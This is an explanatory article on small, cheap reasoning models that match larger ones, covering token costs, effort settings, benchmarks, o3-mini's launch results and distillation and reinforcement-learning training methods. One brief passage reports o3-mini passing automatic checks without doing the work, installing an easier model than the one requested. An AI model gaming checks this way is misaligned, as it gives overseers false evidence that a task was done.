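# Small reasoning models that match larger ones on science and coding benchmarks

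## Small reasoning models and how their cost is counted

A small reasoning model is a language model that costs little to run and writes out intermediate steps before answering. Since early 2025, such models have repeatedly matched the science, mathematics and coding scores of larger or more expensive models released months earlier. The reference case is o3-mini, which OpenAI released on 31 January 2025. OpenAI (2025) called it the most cost-efficient model in its reasoning series and reported that, at its medium reasoning setting, it matched o1, OpenAI's broader reasoning model, in mathematics, coding and science. OpenAI did not say how large either model was.

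### From parameters to written reasoning

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, pieces that are usually a short word or part of one. Its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts text well, and current models have anywhere from a few billion of them to more than a trillion. Developers train a given version once. Inference, which means running the finished model to produce answers, happens every time somebody sends a question. The model produces its answer one token at a time, and in an ordinary ("dense") model every token takes a pass through all the parameters. As a rule of thumb, that pass costs two arithmetic operations per parameter, so:

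computation per answer ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens

A model with 10 billion parameters that writes 10,000 tokens does about as much arithmetic as a model with 100 billion parameters that writes 1,000. Much of the case for small reasoning models rests on using fewer parameters and generating more tokens.

A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers, whereas earlier chatbots started on the answer straight away. It splits the problem up, tries an approach, checks it and may start again. Developers teach this either by distillation (training the model on the written output of a stronger one) or by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model attempts problems and an automatic check rewards correct answers. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, a model may use from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens per answer, depending on the problem.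 Customers do not see the raw reasoning text but pay for it at the same rate as the visible answer. If the reasoning uses up the token limit before the answer begins, they pay without receiving an answer, so OpenAI suggests leaving room for at least 25,000 tokens at first.

Most developers let the customer choose how much of this working the model does, through a setting called reasoning effort. O3-mini had three levels (low, medium and high), and some of OpenAI's late-2026 models go up to "max". The setting doesn't change the model's parameters. More effort usually raises the overall score, though not on every task. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 89 tasks that an AI agent carries out in a computer terminal. When they raised the setting from high to extra-high, the model solved five new tasks and failed eight that it had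 solved before. They ran each task only once per setting, and in a follow-up with four runs, such reversals were about as common as chance would produce. The results are therefore weak evidence that extra reasoning does harm, but better evidence that it doesn't guarantee an improvement on a particular task.

A score therefore describes a model at a particular effort setting. Leaving the setting unspecified doesn't make two models comparable, because their defaults may differ. Moon (2026), in *The Price of Thinking*, found that the GPT-5.6 models used medium effort when a customer sent no setting, while the documented default for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was high.

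Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design, which sends each token through only a fraction of the network. The total parameter count of such a model determines how much memory it needs, while the active parameter count largely determines how much arithmetic each token takes. Google's Gemma 4 26B-A4B stores 26 billion parameters and uses about 4 billion per token. In *The Reasoning Tax*, Wani, Dholakia and Ellison (2026) ran it and the dense Gemma 4 31B on an eight-chip server. The mixture-of-experts model produced 94,000 tokens a second, compared with 33,000 for the dense model, at about a third of the cost per token. On the same machine, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, with 397 billion total parameters and 17 billion active, was faster and cheaper per token than a dense Qwen model with 27 billion. Wani, Dholakia and Ellison work for Lenovo, which sells servers, so their comparisons between owned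 hardware and cloud services call for care, though this matters less when they compare two models on one machine.

### What "small" means

Anyone can download and run the parameters of an open-weight model, so its size is public. What counts as "small" has always depended on the time. In June 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) described Cohere's coding model North Mini Code as "small", though it has 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active. Few people would have called that small in 2019.

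Most commercial models have no published parameter count. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists the model's reasoning level, speed, price and context window (how much text it can handle at once). In late 2026, OpenAI's standard rates covered a hundredfold range, from $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Astra, through GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra, down to 10 cents and 50 cents for GPT-6 Luna. Luna is the "small" model in the sense that it is the cheapest and quickest to respond. It may well have the fewest parameters too, but outsiders can only guess. When the programmer Simon Willison (2026) compared Luna's predecessor with open models of 27 billion, 753 billion and 1.7 trillion parameters, he could only list its size as "unknown", though it was presumably well above 27 billion.

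A model's price is a poor guide to its size, because the price can change while the model stays the same. At the end of July 2026 OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by roughly 80%, to 20 cents per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens, which Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) linked to a price fight with Anthropic and cheap Chinese models. Price also varies with the class of service. For GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's list price per million input tokens starts at $4 in the cheapest class and rises to $24 in the fastest.

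Sometimes ranking models by size gives the opposite order from ranking them by price. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the cheap tier of a Chinese developer's range, has 304 billion parameters, and Willison noted a price of 27 cents per million output tokens. The dense Qwen3.6-27B has less than a tenth as many parameters, but Wani and colleagues recorded a cloud price of $3.60 per million tokens.

When a developer does not disclose parameter counts, a claim that a small model matched a large one is best read as meaning that a cheaper model matched a more expensive one. The difference matters because a capable model with few parameters can run on hardware that a university group or an individual owns, and if its weights are open, nobody can take it back. A cheap commercial tier stays on the developer's servers, where the developer can monitor its use, change the price or switch it off.

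### The benchmarks

Five tests carry most of the comparisons.

GPQA Diamond consists of 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, each with four options, so guessing earns 25%. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), the benchmark's makers chose them from a pool of 448, keeping questions that both of two experts answered correctly and most skilled non-experts got wrong. On the full pool, experts scored 65%, and non-experts with web access and over half an hour per question scored 34%. With 198 questions, luck can move a score near 75% by about six points in either direction. The research group Epoch AI gives no credit for answers in the wrong format, which has put some models below the guessing rate. The best models now have little room left to improve on the test. The testing company Vals AI, whose *GPQA Diamond* page shows top scores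 of about 95%, has stopped running it on new releases.

AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a competition for strong secondary-school students in the United States. It has 30 problems a year, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so guessing rarely works. Because each problem is worth 3.3 percentage points, evaluators often run the set several times and average the scores. Sun and colleagues ran each problem ten times. Some developers also publish the result of a majority vote over many attempts (64 in OpenAI's charts for o3-mini), which is a different measure from a single attempt and takes more compute.

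Old AIME papers are widely available online, so a model's training data may contain the test questions or close variants, a problem called contamination. Moon found what looks like an instance. Claude Sonnet 5 at low effort correctly answered two problems from the 2025 paper in about ten tokens each, too few to contain any working. It used 755 and 1,627 tokens on the problems in the same positions in the 2026 paper, which students sat after the model's documented knowledge cutoff.

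The website Codeforces runs programming contests and rates its human participants on an Elo-type scale, like the one in chess. Developers estimate the rating a model would earn. Ratings measure strength relative to other participants. Under the usual Elo formula, the probability of beating an opponent rated *d* points lower is 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)), so a 200-point lead means winning about 76% of the time. The scale has no maximum and no baseline score from random guessing. A model's estimated rating also depends on how the developer simulated the contest, including how many submissions the model could make.

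LiveCodeBench also uses contest problems, but its maintainers keep adding new ones and record when each appeared. Evaluators can then restrict a test to problems published after a model's training data ends. A program counts as correct if it passes hidden tests, and the score is the percentage of problems solved. The number of problems depends on the dates the evaluator chooses, so two LiveCodeBench scores are comparable only if they cover the same period. (LiveBench, whose coding section appears in the o3-mini notice, is a separate benchmark.)

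SWE-bench Verified comes closer to a programmer's daily work. Princeton HAL's *SWE-bench Verified* page explains that the model gets a code repository and a description of a problem from GitHub, the code-hosting site, and has to write a patch that fixes it. Tests then check whether the patch works. The set has 500 tasks from 12 Python projects, but OpenAI ran o3-mini only on the 477 that worked on its systems, and Epoch AI uses the 484 that worked on its own. Scores depend heavily on the scaffold, the software that lets the model open files and run commands.

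Expert programmers chose the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified from 1,699 candidates, with three people reviewing each one. OpenAI later audited 138 tasks that its o3 model repeatedly failed, and *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that reviewers found material faults in 59.4% of them. The benchmark's reputation has suffered, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels it "Flawed". The share of faulty tasks in the whole set is probably lower, because the audit covered only tasks that o3 repeatedly failed. Still, such faults limit the highest scores, which makes strong models look more alike than they are.

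### Price per token and cost per task

Providers quote a price per token, usually per million, with one rate for input (what the customer sends) and a higher one for output. The money that a customer actually spends on one question is the cost per task:

cost = input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price

Reasoning tokens count as output. A sample usage record in OpenAI's *Reasoning models* guide shows 75 input tokens and 1,186 output tokens, of which 1,024 were reasoning. At GPT-6.2 Sol's standard rates of $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, that exchange would cost about 1.2 cents, and 85% of that would pay for reasoning tokens, which the customer never reads. That share is low compared with the reasoning runs that Wani and colleagues analysed, where reasoning tokens accounted for a median of 94.7% of the cost.

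It follows that the model with cheaper tokens can be the more expensive one to use. Take two invented models that each answer the same 500-token question:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Input price per million tokens | $0.50 | $2.00 |
| Output price per million tokens | $2.00 | $10.00 |
| Output tokens, reasoning included | 30,000 | 4,000 |
| Cost of input | $0.00025 | $0.001 |
| Cost of output | $0.060 | $0.040 |
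| Cost of the answer | about $0.060 | $0.041 |

Model A's output tokens cost a fifth as much as Model B's, but its answer costs nearly 50% more because it generates seven and a half times as many tokens. Model A's answer would be cheaper only if it used fewer than about 20,400 tokens.

Reasoning models with lower list prices fairly often cost more in total. In *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared eight reasoning models on nine kinds of task and found that this happened in 21.8% of pairings. In the worst case, the model with the lower list price cost 28 times more. A later version of the study, which Moon cites, found the same reversal in roughly a third of 336 comparisons. Open-weight models may be especially prone to it, since Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models* found that they used 1.5 to 4 times as many tokens as closed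 models.

The two-term formula works for a single question and answer. But an agent working through a long task sends its growing history back to the model at every step, and providers charge a reduced rate for input they have recently processed and kept ("cached" input), so the formula needs a third term, cached tokens × cached price. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) priced a set of coding tasks at the rates for Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model. Cached input made up 90% of the tokens and 27% of the bill at low effort. Output made up under 4% of the tokens and more than half of the bill.

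Reasoning can make a model cheaper to run when histories are long. On tasks that GPT-5.6 Luna solved at every setting, Sun and colleagues found that it cost 4.6 times as much with reasoning switched off as at low effort, because it took an average of 21.5 steps instead of 5.4.

Waiting time is calculated similarly, by dividing the number of tokens by the speed at which the model writes them. Artificial Analysis reports cost and time per task by dividing a model's totals on the company's collection of benchmarks by the number of tasks. In June 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.6, from the tier below Anthropic's Opus models, took 13.5 minutes per task, while the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 took 6.4 minutes, because Sonnet wrote far more tokens.

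Neither figure accounts for wrong answers, so evaluators also divide total spending by the number of correct answers. In Moon's test, Claude Sonnet 5 cost 7.0 cents per attempt at AIME problems and 7.7 cents per correct answer. The gap is much wider for a model that is usually wrong, so even a very cheap one may not save money.

### The cost frontier

The cost frontier is the set of models for which no other model is both cheaper and better on the measure in use. It is used to exclude models that nobody should choose from a comparison. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) use a version of it in *The Price of Progress* to track prices over time, dropping any model that an earlier one already beat on both score and cost.

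Moon's results for the 30 problems of AIME 2026, with the effort setting left at its default, make a convenient example:

| Model | Correct | Cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 93% | $0.023 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91% | $0.070 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 100% | $0.216 |

Terra is on the cost-score frontier because no model here is cheaper, and Fable 5 is on it because none scores higher. Sonnet 5 is not, since Terra scored slightly better at a third of the cost. The choice between Terra and Fable 5 depends on how much a correct answer is worth, because Fable 5 solved the last two problems but cost over nine times as much per attempt.

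Terra and Sonnet differ clearly in cost but not in score. The 95% interval for cost is 1.7 to 3.0 cents for Terra and 4.4 to 10.1 cents for Sonnet. Terra got 28 of 30 right in a single pass, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 78% to 99%, so Sonnet could easily be better at math. Sonnet might also return to the frontier on a coding test, or if waiting time were measured instead of money.

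### Kinds of evidence

The claim that small models catch up with large ones rests on several kinds of evidence, each of which can answer a different question. Developers' reports show what score a company obtained with settings it chose, but they seldom explain how the model reached it. To find that out, researchers run training experiments, in which they change one part of the training process and see whether a small model's score changes. In inference experiments, they leave the training alone and vary how long a model reasons, to find out when a small model with a long answer is a better use of compute than a large one with a short answer.

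Price records show how fast the cost of reaching a fixed score has fallen, but they mix technical progress with the effects of competition, such as the competition that cut Luna's price by 80%. Model-size studies show what models with few parameters can do, but they need published parameter counts. They often use capability density, which is benchmark performance per parameter measured against a reference family of models. Independent tests check whether a small model's scores hold up on new questions and unfamiliar tasks, and whether its safety holds up as well as its mathematics. Lag studies measure the frontier lag, which is the time between the best model first reaching a score and a cheap, open or locally run model reaching it. Forecasts of how AI capabilities will spread rely most on the frontier lag, which is only as reliable as the benchmark used to measure it.

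## What developers report: o3-mini and the small models that followed

### From o1-mini to o3-mini

OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and the faster, cheaper o1-mini, in September 2024 and the full o1 in December. On 20 December, it previewed o1-mini's successor, o3-mini, in a livestream alongside o3, its next large model. Willison (2024), in *Live blog*, copied the scores from the slides and noted that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, planned to launch o3-mini around the end of January.

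Eleven days before o3-mini came out on 31 January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model that set off a broad sell-off in AI stocks. According to a Wired report cited in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI makes its o3-mini reasoning model generally available* (2025), OpenAI brought the launch forward in response. *Reasoning in High Gear*, an article published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, notes that OpenAI said it had kept to its original schedule. Altman's remark in December supports OpenAI on the date. R1 may have had more influence on the price, which The Decoder described as a likely response to DeepSeek's low rates.

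O3-mini replaced o1-mini in ChatGPT. Plus and Team subscribers could send 150 messages a day instead of 50, and free users got access to a reasoning model for the first time. The free version ran at medium effort, while paying users could also choose high.

### Which effort level matched o1

OpenAI made the general claim at the top of its announcement that o3-mini at medium effort matched o1, but the results further down vary more by test.

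On AIME 2024, o3-mini did about as well as o1-mini at low effort and about as well as o1 at medium effort. At high effort it beat both. On GPQA Diamond it beat o1-mini even at low effort, but in its detailed results OpenAI reported a match with o1 only at high effort. This conflicts with OpenAI's summary, which lists GPQA as a test where medium effort was enough to match o1.

In programming contests, medium effort did suffice for o3-mini to match o1. The December slides listed Codeforces ratings of 1891 for o1 and 1697, 1997 and 2073 for o3-mini at low, medium and high effort. By the Elo formula, o3-mini at medium effort would beat o1 about 65% of the time, so OpenAI's word "matches" may understate the result. OpenAI also reported that o3-mini at medium effort outscored o1 at high effort on the coding part of LiveBench.

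SWE-bench Verified was a closer contest. On the launch-day chart that The Decoder reproduced, o3-mini scored 49.3% at high effort, and OpenAI's earlier models ranged from 41% to 48%. (The text description of the chart on OpenAI's page gives o3-mini 48.9%, a difference of about two tasks.)

FrontierMath is a set of research-level mathematics problems. At high effort and with a tool for running Python code, o3-mini solved over 32% of them on the first attempt, including more than 28% of the difficult "T3" problems. OpenAI called these numbers provisional and claimed only that o3-mini had improved on its predecessor, not that it matched o1.

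OpenAI didn't say how close two scores had to be to count as "comparable", but the two models do seem roughly equal overall. Epoch AI's *o3-mini* page lists both at 141 on an index that combines many benchmarks.

### Two sets of scores

Published scores for o3-mini differ, even at the same high effort setting. The text descriptions of the charts in OpenAI's announcement list 83.6% on AIME 2024, 77.0% on GPQA Diamond and 2073 on Codeforces. Other accounts of the launch list 87.3% on AIME and 79.7% on GPQA. The lower scores are most likely from the version OpenAI previewed in December, and the higher ones from the version it launched in January.

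The Codeforces rating is the clearest clue, since 2073 was already on the slides Willison saw six weeks before the launch. The claims about mathematics also changed. In December, the presenters said that o3-mini at high effort matched o1, which had scored 83.3% on AIME. A score of 83.6% would fit that claim. In January, OpenAI wrote that o3-mini outperformed o1, which fits 87.3% better. The LiveBench coding results also improved relative to o1. On the December slides, o3-mini at medium effort scored 72.3%, behind o1's 76.6%, but in the January text it was ahead.

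OpenAI kept training the model over this period. Outside testers had a "near-final" version in early January. In the system card, the technical and safety report published with the model, OpenAI (2025) said that the launched version had the same base model as the near-final one, with small improvements from further training.

The explanation fits GPQA less well, because OpenAI went back to the lower figure. When it released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI published a chart showing o3-mini at 87.3% on AIME but 77.0% on GPQA. The company's public table of evaluation results, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms' *simple-evals* page, lists 77.2%. The launched model's GPQA score may therefore be about 77%, and 79.7% may have been a lucky run.

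Both gaps are small, at about five of 198 questions on GPQA and about one of 30 problems on AIME. But o1, which o3-mini is said to have matched, scored 78.0% on GPQA, so o3-mini did slightly better or slightly worse than o1 depending on which of its GPQA figures is used.

### Speed, price and testers' preferences

OpenAI reports that o3-mini took an average of 7.7 seconds to respond, 24% less than o1-mini's 10.16 seconds. Its first token also arrived about 2.5 seconds sooner. That is almost exactly the total time saved, so o3-mini probably responded faster by starting its answer sooner rather than by writing it faster.

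OpenAI measured this speed at medium effort, but the highest benchmark scores came from high effort, which takes longer, so a customer could not have both at once. The comparison was with o1-mini; OpenAI said that o3-mini was also faster than o1 but gave no number. The improvement over o1-mini may not have lasted, because OpenAI now recommends o3-mini on its *o1-mini* page as the more intelligent model "at the same latency and price".

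O3-mini costs about 93% less than o1. OpenAI's *Pricing* page lists o3-mini at $1.10 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens, and o1 at $15 and $60. O1-mini now costs the same as o3-mini, but it used to cost $3 and $12, according to *Reasoning in High Gear*. Compared with that earlier price, o3-mini was 63% cheaper than the model it replaced.

These are prices per token, and OpenAI did not publish how many tokens o3-mini used at each effort level. At list prices, o3-mini's output would cost more than o1's only if it generated more than 13 times as many tokens. That is unlikely on ordinary questions, so o3-mini was almost certainly cheaper per task too, but the announcement doesn't include enough information to calculate by how much.

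OpenAI also asked outside experts to compare answers from o3-mini and o1-mini. They preferred o3-mini's answers 56% of the time and found 39% fewer major errors in them on difficult real-world questions. The drop in errors is the more impressive result, as 56% is not far from an even split. OpenAI did not include o1 in this comparison, so the results show that o3-mini improved on the previous small model, but not whether experts would have found it as good as the large one.

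### Where o3-mini fell short of o1

O3-mini could not take images as input, and OpenAI told developers to keep using o1 for visual reasoning. The company also still described o1 as its broader model for general knowledge.

OpenAI's o3-mini did much worse than o1 on factual knowledge. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, o3-mini at high effort answered 13.8% correctly, compared with 47% for o1 and 39% for GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model that does not reason before answering. The gap was narrower on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, where o3-mini scored 86.9% and o1 scored 92.3%. *Reasoning in High Gear*, which reports these figures, attributes the weakness to o3-mini's smaller size. This is plausible, because a model can work out the answer to a mathematics problem but has to have stored an obscure date, though it is unconfirmed because OpenAI has not disclosed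 the model's size.

In the December preview, o3-mini was less reliable than o1 at giving answers in a fixed format, which developers often need so that another program can read them. On OpenAI's internal test of this, o3-mini got between 85.8% and 89.8% right, depending on effort, while o1 got 99.7%. On function calling, where the model asks another program to do something, o3-mini at medium effort equalled o1 at 95.2%.

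o3-mini's results on longer tasks were mixed. MLE-bench consists of 75 data-science competitions in which the model has to design and train machine-learning models. According to OpenAI, o1-preview won at least a bronze medal in 37% of them when given ten attempts, more than ten percentage points ahead of o3-mini. On another set of tasks, o3-mini sometimes passed the automatic check without having done the work. For example, when asked to set up a server running a particular language model, it installed an easier one in several runs. OpenAI discovered these passes by reading through the successful attempts and did not count them.

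### How the scaffold changes the score

OpenAI's system card contains two more SWE-bench Verified scores for o3-mini, 39% and 61%. Both runs used the same 477 tasks and differed mainly in the scaffold.

o3-mini scored 39% with Agentless, an open-source scaffold that takes a model through a fixed sequence of steps. OpenAI gave the model five tries at each task and averaged the success rate over the tries that produced a patch. A task with no patch counted as failed. The model scored 61% with OpenAI's internal tools, which let it edit files and debug its changes repeatedly. OpenAI averaged that score over four tries.

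The gap of 22 percentage points is roughly 105 tasks. The scaffold probably accounts for most of it. The run with internal tools also used a slightly different, non-final version of the model, which may explain some of the gap, but the versions of o3-mini differed by only a few points on other tests.

The choice of scaffold also changes which model scores higher. With Agentless, o1 scored 48%, nine points more than o3-mini, so by that measure the small model had not caught up. Yet in its announcement OpenAI called o3-mini its best released model on this benchmark, based on the 49.3%, without naming the scaffold used. OpenAI did not publish a score for o1 with the internal tools, which would have been the fairest comparison with the 61%.

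The choice had practical consequences, since OpenAI cited o3-mini's SWE-bench performance when it rated the model a medium risk for autonomy.

Tools can also lower a score. OpenAI tested whether its models could reproduce code changes that its own engineers had made. The model received the code as it stood before the change and a description of what to do, and a hidden test checked the result. The Decoder reported that o1 succeeded on 12% of these tasks and o3-mini on none. OpenAI attributed o3-mini's score mostly to a failure to follow instructions. The model kept trying to use command-line tools that did not exist instead of the Python tools it had, even after repeated corrections. Its score is therefore little evidence of whether it could have written the code, though it gives some indication of how the model would have fared in a workplace with unfamiliar tools.

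### The small tier after o3-mini

OpenAI released o3-mini's successor, o4-mini, alongside the full o3 on 16 April 2025, less than eleven weeks after o3-mini. OpenAI's *o4-mini* page lists it at the same price as o3-mini, $1.10 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens, but o4-mini also accepts images. OpenAI (2025) reported that o4-mini's cost-performance frontier on the 2025 AIME "strictly improves" on o3-mini's, meaning that o4-mini scored higher at any given cost.

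O4-mini came close to o3, a larger model released the same day. It scored 81.4% on GPQA Diamond, compared with 83.3% for o3, and 68.1% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 69.1%. On Codeforces, where both models could use tools, o4-mini scored slightly higher, with 2719 to o3's 2706.

O4-mini's lead over o3-mini is harder to measure. OpenAI's later charts list Codeforces ratings of 2719 for o4-mini with tools and 2073 for o3-mini without them. In the same charts, tools raised gpt-oss-120b's rating by 159 points and gpt-oss-20b's by 286. If o3-mini would have gained a similar amount, tools explain between a quarter and a little under half of the 646-point gap, and the rest reflects real progress made in under three months.

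The two gpt-oss models, released in August 2025, are useful because their sizes are public, about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters. OpenAI wrote in *Introducing gpt-oss* that the smaller one, gpt-oss-20b, matched or exceeded o3-mini on tests that included competition coding, mathematics and tool calling. If so, 20 billion parameters were enough for much of what o3-mini could do. The list did not include GPQA, on which gpt-oss-20b scored 71.5%, 5.5 points below o3-mini. Although it did include tool calling, OpenAI's own chart for one such test, in which the model acts as a customer-service agent for a shop, shows gpt-oss-20b at 54.8% and o3-mini at 57.6%.

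GPT-5 mini replaced o4-mini that same month, at 25 cents per million input tokens and $2 per million output tokens. Prices then went up again. GPT-5.4 mini cost 75 cents and $4.50, and when OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 Luna in June 2026, Willison (2026) quoted its price as $1 and $6. Luna's output tokens cost more than o3-mini's had 17 months earlier, until an 80% price cut at the end of July brought them well below that level.

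OpenAI attributed the price cut to greater efficiency. According to *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026), the larger GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote some of the software that runs the models, which lowered the cost of serving them by 20%, and its experiments made token generation over 15% more efficient. If these two gains multiply, they lower costs by about 30%. OpenAI mentioned other improvements without quantifying them, so efficiency may explain more than that. But the company cut the price of the mid-range GPT-5.6 Terra by only 20% and left Sol's unchanged, which looks more like a commercial decision about where competition was strongest. The cut also came unusually soon, three weeks after launch, whereas price cuts often come months after, as Axios noted.

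OpenAI's reported results for Luna are harder to compare with those for o3-mini. The company said that Luna performed about as well as the best models of a year before, at roughly 6% of the cost per task and nearly nine times the speed, but did not name those models. It also reported that Luna outperformed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional work, at an estimated cost per task nearly 99% lower.

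Google's Gemini Flash and Anthropic's Claude Haiku models occupy a similar place to Luna in their developers' ranges.

The table gives one result for each small model that OpenAI compared with another specific model. Prices are per million input and output tokens.

| Small model | Released | Price | Reported result | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | January 2025 | $1.10 / $4.40 | 87.3% on AIME 2024 | o1: 83.3%, at $15 / $60 |
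| o4-mini | April 2025 | $1.10 / $4.40 | 68.1% on SWE-bench Verified | o3: 69.1%, now at $2 / $8 |
| gpt-oss-20b | August 2025 | free to download | 60.7% on SWE-bench Verified | o3-mini: 49.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | July 2026 | $0.20 / $1.20 after the cut | ahead on Agents' Last Exam | Claude Fable 5, at roughly 100 times the cost per task |

### What developers leave out

OpenAI calls o3-mini a small model, and its price and speed make that believable. But OpenAI hasn't published a parameter count, so outsiders can't tell whether it is half the size of o1 or a twentieth. They also can't calculate how much of its performance comes from its parameters and how much from the length of its reasoning.

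The training recipe is nearly as obscure. OpenAI wrote in the system card that it first trained o3-mini on public data and its own datasets, then used reinforcement learning to teach it to reason, a description that would fit most reasoning models. OpenAI did not mention whether o3-mini had learned from the outputs of a larger model. This matters a good deal for forecasting, because if small models catch up mainly by imitating large ones, somebody has to build the large one first. OpenAI did disclose that training gpt-oss took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips for the larger model and almost ten times less for the smaller one.

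A developer also chooses which settings to compare, and that choice can determine which model scores higher. O4-mini scored 81.4% on GPQA Diamond at high effort. In OpenAI's *simple-evals* table, o3 scored 83.4% at high effort and 78.6% at low effort, so o4-mini's score falls between them. Less visible settings matter too. When OpenAI let the models hold more text in context on SWE-bench, o4-mini's score rose by about 3% and o3's by less than 1%. O4-mini's gain was larger than the difference between the two models' scores.

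Where OpenAI gives error bars, they don't account for any of this. For the safety-related tests in the system card, it calculated them by resampling the model's attempts while keeping the set of questions fixed, so they show how much the score might change if the same model were run on the same questions again. OpenAI acknowledged that a different set of equally hard questions could change the score more. A different scaffold could too.

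## Training experiments: how small models are taught to reason

OpenAI has not published how it trained o3-mini, but since January 2025 other researchers have trained many small open-weight models to reason and explained how they did it. Because these researchers controlled the training, their experiments can show which methods work on a small model with a given amount of data. The experiments don't reveal which methods OpenAI used, and a different method might work best for a company with far more data and compute.

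Nearly all of this work uses distillation, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or one followed by the other.

### Distillation

For distillation, researchers need a set of problems and a strong reasoning model to act as the teacher. The teacher writes out solutions with all its working, often several per problem. When the researchers know the correct answer to a problem, they can discard every solution with a wrong answer, which is called rejection sampling. They then fine-tune the student, a small model that can already write, by training it further on the remaining solutions. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated) describes how DeepSeek built a dataset for R1 this way. DeepSeek kept the best of many candidate solutions and added material unrelated to reasoning, for a total of about 800,000 samples.

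Fine-tuning minimises a quantity called the loss. For a problem *x* and a teacher's solution made up of tokens *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on, it is:

loss = − Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here p is the probability that the student assigns to the teacher's next token after reading the problem and the solution so far. A token assigned a 90% probability adds 0.11 to the loss, and one assigned 1% adds 4.6. Training adjusts the student's parameters to reduce the total loss, so the student becomes more likely to write what the teacher wrote.

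Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning*, derive this loss from a more ambitious goal, which is for the student to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible solution:

gap = Σ p_teacher(y | x) × [log p_teacher(y | x) − log p_student(y | x)]

The sum runs over all possible solutions *y*. Training the student can't change the first logarithm, so it drops out. There are too many solutions to add up, so researchers use only the ones the teacher wrote, which leaves the fine-tuning loss.

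This shortcut trains the student on the tokens the teacher wrote but leaves out how likely the teacher was to write other tokens. If the teacher happened to write an unusual token to which the student already assigns too high a probability, fine-tuning raises that probability further. The student is also trained only on the teacher's text, but in use it has to continue from its own text, including its mistakes.

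### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own solutions. It makes several attempts at a problem, and a program checks each one, either by comparing the final answer with the known one or by running the code on tests. A correct attempt typically earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. DeepSeek's version of the method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), then compares each attempt with the others at the same problem:

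advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose a model makes four attempts and one is correct. The average reward is 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.43. The correct attempt gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.43, or about +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.43, or about −0.58. The update makes every token of the correct attempt more likely and every token of the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to these advantages. Because all tokens in an attempt share the same advantage, a poor step in a correct solution gets as much credit as a good one.

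GRPO also limits how much a single round of training can change the model. In the physics experiment in *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (Woodward, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a correct attempt stopped contributing once its probability had risen by 28%, and a wrong one stopped once its probability had fallen by 20%.

If all four attempts are wrong, or all four are right, each score equals the group average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Reinforcement learning therefore needs problems that the model solves only some of the time.

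Woodward and colleagues show that a GRPO update without its limits and scaling is approximately the fine-tuning loss applied to the model's own attempts, with positive weights for correct attempts and negative weights for wrong ones. The main difference between the two methods is that GRPO trains the model on solutions it wrote itself, rather than on solutions from another source.

### DeepSeek-R1 and its distilled models

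In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) first applied reinforcement learning to a large model with 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active, that had not been fine-tuned on worked solutions. Training ran for 10,400 steps. At each step, the model attempted 32 problems 16 times each, for a total of more than five million attempts. Its score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew longer, and it began to check its work and try alternatives, although the reward depended only on correctness and format.

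DeepSeek's R1-Zero produced output that was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English. DeepSeek added further stages of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to produce R1, then used R1's data to fine-tune six smaller open models from the Qwen and Llama families. It did not apply reinforcement learning to these six models, though Guo and colleagues expected that doing so would improve them considerably.

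| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench | Codeforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, distilled | 28.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% | 954 |
| Qwen 7B, distilled | 55.5% | 49.1% | 37.6% | 1189 |
| Llama 8B, distilled | 50.4% | 49.0% | 39.6% | 1205 |
| Qwen 14B, distilled | 69.7% | 59.1% | 53.1% | 1481 |
| Qwen 32B, distilled | 72.6% | 62.1% | 57.2% | 1691 |
| Llama 70B, distilled | 70.0% | 65.2% | 57.5% | 1633 |
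| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8% | 71.5% | 65.9% | 2029 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 9.3% | 49.9% | 32.9% | 759 |

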